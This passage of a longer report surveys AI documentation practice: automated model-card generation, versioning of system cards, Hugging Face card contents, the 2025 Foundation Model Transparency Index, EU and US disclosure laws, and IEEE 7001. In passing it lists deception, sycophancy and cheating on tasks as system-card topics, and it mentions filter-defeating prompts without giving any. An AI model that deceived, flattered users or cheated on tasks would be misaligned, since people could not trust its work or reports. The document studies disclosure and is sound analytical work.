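Writing a model card takes time, and many developers who share models on public platforms never do it. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had a language model write cards for 48 popular models that already had detailed ones, using each model's files and research papers. Of the generated cards, 26 (54%) were entirely correct. The others typically had one inaccurate section, usually because a citation did not support the text or the language model had speculated.

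With only 48 cards, the true share of fully correct ones could be between about 40% and 67%. It may well be lower for ordinary models, since research papers were the most useful input and many models have no paper. The generated cards also resembled the originals less in sections that required interpretation, such as caveats and recommendations, where a reader would look for limitations.

Toma and colleagues had better results when the language model only rearranged an existing card to fit the standard template. It misplaced content in 1.9% of sections, and the median card lost 4.5% of its pieces of information, which is a small loss unless the missing pieces include a warning.

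Zhang and colleagues built a much larger test from 2,541 sets of documents, each with a paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page. They found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the sources, so a card with every field filled in is not necessarily better. Three language models that drafted cards for the project agreed closely on fields such as ethical considerations, mostly because the sources contained little about them. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that such a section is right. Language models also wrote the reference cards, and two human experts gave a sample of them average ratings of 3.7 to 4.5 out of 5.

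There is also an objection in principle to automation. Gebru and colleagues want people to write datasheets by hand, because the questions are meant to make creators think about their data and perhaps change how they collect it. Arnold and colleagues expect software to fill in most of a FactSheet while developers build the service. Software is good at recording version numbers, dates and test results, which people can miscopy. A person needs to think about the limitations, because a language model that summarises existing files cannot report a failure that nobody has tested for.

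### Documents for systems that keep changing

A serious objection to all these documents is that they are static, while the systems they describe keep changing. In one of Mitchell and colleagues' own examples, the first version of a program that scores comments for toxicity did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but by the fifth version its developers had largely evened out its performance. Users of the fifth version who relied on a card for the first would have overestimated the problem.

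A single product name may cover more than one version of a system. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in August 2026, people who used it through the coding tool Codex still had an earlier version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) distinguishes the two by month of release. Without the month, a customer could not know which results applied to the version they were using.

Arnold and colleagues propose issuing a new FactSheet whenever the service changes and keeping all the old ones. Suppliers may add test results to a FactSheet but never remove any. If an applicant challenges a refusal from July, the bank can find out which version of the service made the decision and what the engineers knew about that version at the time.

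Developers also revise cards when the system has not changed. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publishing it, fixing the description of one result and several figures that carried the wrong model's name. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Both companies listed the changes at the front, so returning readers could find them without comparing the two versions. Mowshowitz, a blogger who has reviewed many system cards, now concentrates on what is new in each (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

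Versioning a document does not update the results in it. METR's observations in the Mythos 5.2 card date from 23 September, but the card came out on 9 November. By then METR had published a broader assessment based on much more internal information, and it refers readers to that assessment.

A version number also doesn't help when the system stays the same and its users change. Suppose the bank opens branches in a farming region, and the share of handwritten income documents rises from 5% to 20%. The assistant's overall error rate rises from 1.4% to 2.6%, although the software has not changed. The separate rates of 9% for handwritten documents and 1% for others may still hold, so an entry that states the condition can stay useful after the average is out of date. Arnold and colleagues also recommend comparing a service's performance in use with its results during development, which would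 reveal such a shift.

When the bank changes the assistant, its engineers may not have time to repeat every test immediately. They can keep the old entry and mark it "measured on version 2.3, not yet repeated on 2.4". The clerk should keep typing in handwritten incomes until the engineers have repeated the test.

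## What published documents disclose, what law requires and where disclosure fails

Few developers document a system as thoroughly as the bank's engineers do in these examples. Researchers who counted the contents of published documents found that limitations are among the topics developers most often leave out. Some laws now require disclosure of part of the missing information, but several of the most useful requirements do not apply yet.

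### Model cards on Hugging Face

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (42.8%) had a model card, but these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program searched each card for keywords that mark the standard sections:

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
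|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Only 27.2% of the cards' limitations sections discussed the limits of the model itself, such as the longest text it can take in, so fewer than one card in 20 did (0.174 × 0.272 ≈ 4.7%). Gaps and biases in the training data were another common topic. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained disclaimers, for example that the model was "not intended for production". The evaluation sections mostly gave one overall score instead of separate results for different groups.

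The keyword search probably missed some sections, because developers use so many headings. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found 947 different section names in the documentation of five leading models and 100 Hugging Face cards. Information about usage appeared under 97 of these names. They also rated how fully each of the 100 cards covered 11 topics. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, test metrics and computing needs, about 65% mentioned safety tests, and about 60% mentioned uses to avoid. Many cards mentioned limitations, but few described them in depth. The two studies cannot show whether documentation has improved since 2022. The newer figures look better, but Mamirov and colleagues chose a varied sample of cards and counted even superficial mentions.

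A model's popularity does not guarantee good documentation. In January 2026, Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models, of which 498 had a card and 376 (75.2%) included safety information. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety-related terms in a card. The developer mattered much more. Google and Meta used more of these terms than Alibaba's Qwen team. Liang and colleagues found fuller cards among the most popular models, but they compared those models with the whole platform rather than with each other.

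Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card attracts users. They picked 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote new cards averaging about 600 words, which took 40 minutes each. They then compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with those of 92 similar models whose cards had not changed. Downloads rose moderately for the models with new cards. This suggests that people notice documentation, but not that they understand the models better. A card that clearly described a serious limitation might well reduce downloads, by warning off people whose needs the model did not suit.

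### System cards from the leading developers

The average Hugging Face card in 2022 had 191 words, whereas the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 has more than 200 pages. Mamirov and colleagues compared the documents for five leading models of 2025 and found that the developers emphasised different subjects:

| Model | Main subjects of its documentation |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 3 | Training data, architecture, sustainability, safety tests |
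| xAI's Grok 4.1 | Refusals, resistance to attacks, dangerous uses, training data |
| Meta's Llama 4 | Environmental footprint, compressed versions, safeguards, further training |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | Attacks by outside testers, biological and cyber risks, deception, sycophancy |
| Anthropic's Claude 4.5 | Risks from agents, cyber tests, interpretability, cheating on tasks, the model's welfare |

A hospital choosing between these models could not easily compare their documents, which differ in depth, structure and subject. Developers' newer cards are no easier to compare. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes results on how readable the model's reasoning text is, while the summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 compares the model's harmful responses with those of the previous version, mostly without numbers.

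Long documents can still contain little about ordinary errors. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models score the public documentation of 50 models out of 100 points, settling each score by majority vote. Information about hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) was worth 4 points. Across the 50 models, developers lost 124 of the 200 points available for it. A clerk or a doctor would probably need this information more often than they would need a biological risk assessment.

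### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known comparison of what AI companies disclose is an annual index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Of the questions, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use after release. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to their entries, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

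The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. The companies fell into three clusters:

| Cluster | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| High | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Low | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

Much of the fall since 2024 comes from a change in which companies were scored. The index covered Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and these four averaged 21.5. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of 6 points, compared with 17 for all companies scored.

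The questions also changed. Of the 100, 9 stayed the same, 36 were revised and 55 were new. Many became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for saying that its model generated text, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. The averages therefore cannot show how much less companies disclose than before.

Individual cases provide better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs published the computation, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies have also become less willing to submit transparency reports. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of those contacted agreed to do so in 2024, but only 30% in 2025. The researchers compiled the 2025 reports for Anthropic and Mistral themselves, which may have lowered those companies' scores because they could no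 longer disclose new information in their own reports.

On average, companies earned 27% of the points for the resources used to build a model, 46% for the model itself and 49% for its use after release. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers could not tell whether a high score reflected ability or memorization. The 2025 edition merged limitations into a broader category of risks, so it has no separate score for limitations.

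A company's rank depends heavily on which questions are scored. xAI scored 14 on the index but about 80% in Mamirov and colleagues' study. The studies examined different Grok models, but they also weighted topics differently. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of their points to safety tests and critical risks, while 34% of the index's points were for training data, computation and other resources, where xAI earned almost none. The index is more careful because people checked every score, but neither study measures whether anyone understood the disclosures.

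### What the law requires

Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the neglected topics. Several laws now require some of it:

| Law | Who must inform whom | Required information | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Supplier of a high-risk system informs the business using it | Accuracy, known risks, how to interpret the output | Applies from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
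| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developer of a general-purpose model informs businesses building on it and, on request, regulators | Capabilities, limitations, technical details; also a public summary of training data | Applies since 2 August 2025; developers have until 2 August 2027 for older models |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Business informs a person affected by its decision | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Applies since 2 August 2026, but depends on postponed rules |
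| California's frontier transparency act (SB 53) | Developer of a very large model informs the public | Intended uses and restrictions; from large companies, also catastrophic risks | Applies since 1 January 2026 |
| California's training-data law (AB 2013) | Developer of a generative AI system informs the public | High-level summary of training data | Applies since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developer informs the public and the state | Safety plans; serious incidents | Due to apply from 1 January 2027 |

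Article 13 comes closest to meeting the bank's needs. It requires suppliers of high-risk systems to provide instructions that cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. The act's list of high-risk systems includes those that assess people's creditworthiness, so the bank's loan model would count. A supplier who knew that the model did badly on seasonal workers would have to tell the bank.

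This duty was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed it in July through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules will cover a listed system on the market before December 2027 only if the supplier substantially modifies it afterwards, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A bank that buys a loan model now and never has it substantially modified may therefore never receive the instructions.

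The bank has stronger rights over the language model behind its assistant. Under Article 53, the model's developer must give businesses that build on it enough documentation for "a good understanding" of its capabilities and limitations. The act's list of minimum contents includes intended tasks, architecture, input formats and training data, but not test results or known failures. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this requirement unless the model poses systemic risks. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. Fines for breaches have been possible since August 2026.

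Article 86 gives a refused applicant the right to an explanation, even if an employee made the final decision with the help of a high-risk system. Under the amended dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, Article 86 applies from August 2026, but the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Applicants probably cannot rely on Article 86 before then. In the meantime, an applicant in the EU can seek an explanation under data protection law, as the customer did in the Austrian phone contract case, but only for an automated decision.

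The American laws would hardly help the bank. California's frontier act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, far more than it takes to train a loan model. Developers can meet its disclosure duties in a system card. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to kill more than 50 people. None of this would reveal how often a model misreads handwriting. The training-data law covers smaller generative systems too, but requires only a general description of the data. New York's act, like California's frontier act, concentrates on catastrophic risks.

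Nearly all these duties concern supplying information. The EU came closest to requiring understanding in Article 4 of the AI Act, which originally required businesses to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient "AI literacy". The Omnibus weakened this duty, so businesses must now support the development of AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. The EU's stated reason was the burden on companies, particularly small ones. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that businesses using high-risk systems will still face more specific requirements for competence and training. The bank could meet the general duty by giving its clerks a course, without checking afterwards whether they can recognise a doubtful score.

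### A standard with separate levels for each group

IEEE 7001, a voluntary engineering standard approved in 2021, avoids treating transparency as a single quantity. It distinguishes five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal disputes. For each group, it defines levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5, and each level is a requirement that an assessor can check. For users, the levels are roughly these:

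1. The user receives a manual with examples of how the system will behave.
2. The user can practise with interactive training material.
3. The user can ask the system to explain what it has just done.
4. The user can ask what the system would do in a given situation.
5. The system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user.

For accident investigators, the levels measure how well the system records events. An assessor could therefore give the bank's assistant a high level for investigators, because its logs are complete, and a low one for clerks who have only a manual. The standard does not prescribe a level for any particular product. Buyers can use it to specify the levels they want, and assessors can use it to rate existing systems.

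The levels describe what the system provides, and a higher level may not produce better understanding. An assistant could reach level 3 with fluent explanations that leave out the real reason for a refusal. At level 4, an applicant could ask what would happen with another €3,000 of income. That would be more useful, but only if the answers matched the system's actual decisions, which the bank would have to test separately.

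### Disclosure without understanding or power

*Seeing without Knowing* (2016), by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, makes the best-known argument against relying on disclosure. It challenges the assumption that people who can see inside a system will understand it and can then hold its owners to account. A loan applicant may read the bank's full documentation without understanding it, or may understand that the model penalises seasonal income but have no way to make the bank change it. Ananny and Crawford warn that revealing a problem without any prospect of fixing it can make people cynical. They argue that those who hold systems to account should examine the people and institutions around an algorithm as well as its code.

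One reply is to design disclosure for a particular audience, and the evidence for this is encouraging but limited. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's confidence. But in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, showing people how a model worked made them worse at correcting its large mistakes. Disclosure written for an audience therefore also needs to be tested on that audience.

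The problem of power needs a different remedy, such as a right of appeal or an outside audit whose results the company cannot ignore. Some direct evidence supports audits. One audit found that face-analysis programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ often misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* (2019) repeated the test about a year later and found that the three companies' error rates for this group had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23%. Nobody had measured those two companies earlier, so general technical progress may explain part of the three companies' improvement. The auditors did not need access to the programs' code, but they had to run the programs and publish the results under the companies' names.

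### Too much information

Ananny and Crawford also point out that a company can hide important facts by publishing a great deal. Hospital staff may never find the one result they need in a 200-page system card. Even experts miss public information. For the six companies that did not submit their own reports to the transparency index, Wan and colleagues searched public documents by hand and also had an AI agent search them. On an average of 13 of the 100 questions per company, the agent found information that the researchers had missed, and on an average of 8, the researchers found information that the agent had missed.

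This supports using software to search long documents, but the agent also returned passages that looked relevant and were not. Telling the difference sometimes took an expert, and a clerk could not do it. A short warning backed by the full entry would suit the clerk better, but someone still has to choose what the warning includes, and a clear layout will not help if the bank's engineers leave out handwritten forms.

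### Trade secrets and help to attackers

Companies object that detailed disclosure would help their competitors. IBM's score of 95 on the transparency index shows that a commercial developer can publicly answer nearly all of the index's questions. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, as IBM does, were generally more open than those that sell to consumers. But IBM does not compete to build the most capable models, so it may risk less by describing its methods. Its score is therefore good evidence that blanket secrecy is unnecessary, but weaker evidence against specific trade-secret claims.

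Ananny and Crawford criticise the idea that the only choices are complete secrecy and complete openness. The usual compromise is tiered access, in which regulators or auditors see confidential material and the public sees a summary. The law already uses this approach. In the Austrian case, for example, a court or authority could review the claimed trade secrets. California's frontier act lets companies remove trade secrets from published documents if they describe and justify the omission and keep the full version for five years. The Omnibus clarified the EU AI Office's powers to demand information and conduct inspections.

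Tiered access is also the main answer to the worry that disclosure helps attackers. A developer that publishes the exact wording that defeats a safety filter gives others a method to copy. It can instead give the details to trusted testers, fix the fault and publish a general description. The UK AI Security Institute had such access to GPT-6 Astra before its release, and the developer published the institute's findings on the model's reasoning text. But access often depends on the developer's consent, and Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let outsiders evaluate their models before release.

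How much an attacker would gain from learning about a limitation depends on the limitation. In the hypothetical bank's test of 400 handwritten documents, the assistant overstated the income in 9, or about 2%. An applicant who read this and switched to handwriting would have little chance of getting a higher figure and would be more likely to get one that was too low, so the bank could safely publish the warning. It would have more reason to withhold a phrase that made the assistant approve any application, at least until its engineers had fixed the fault.
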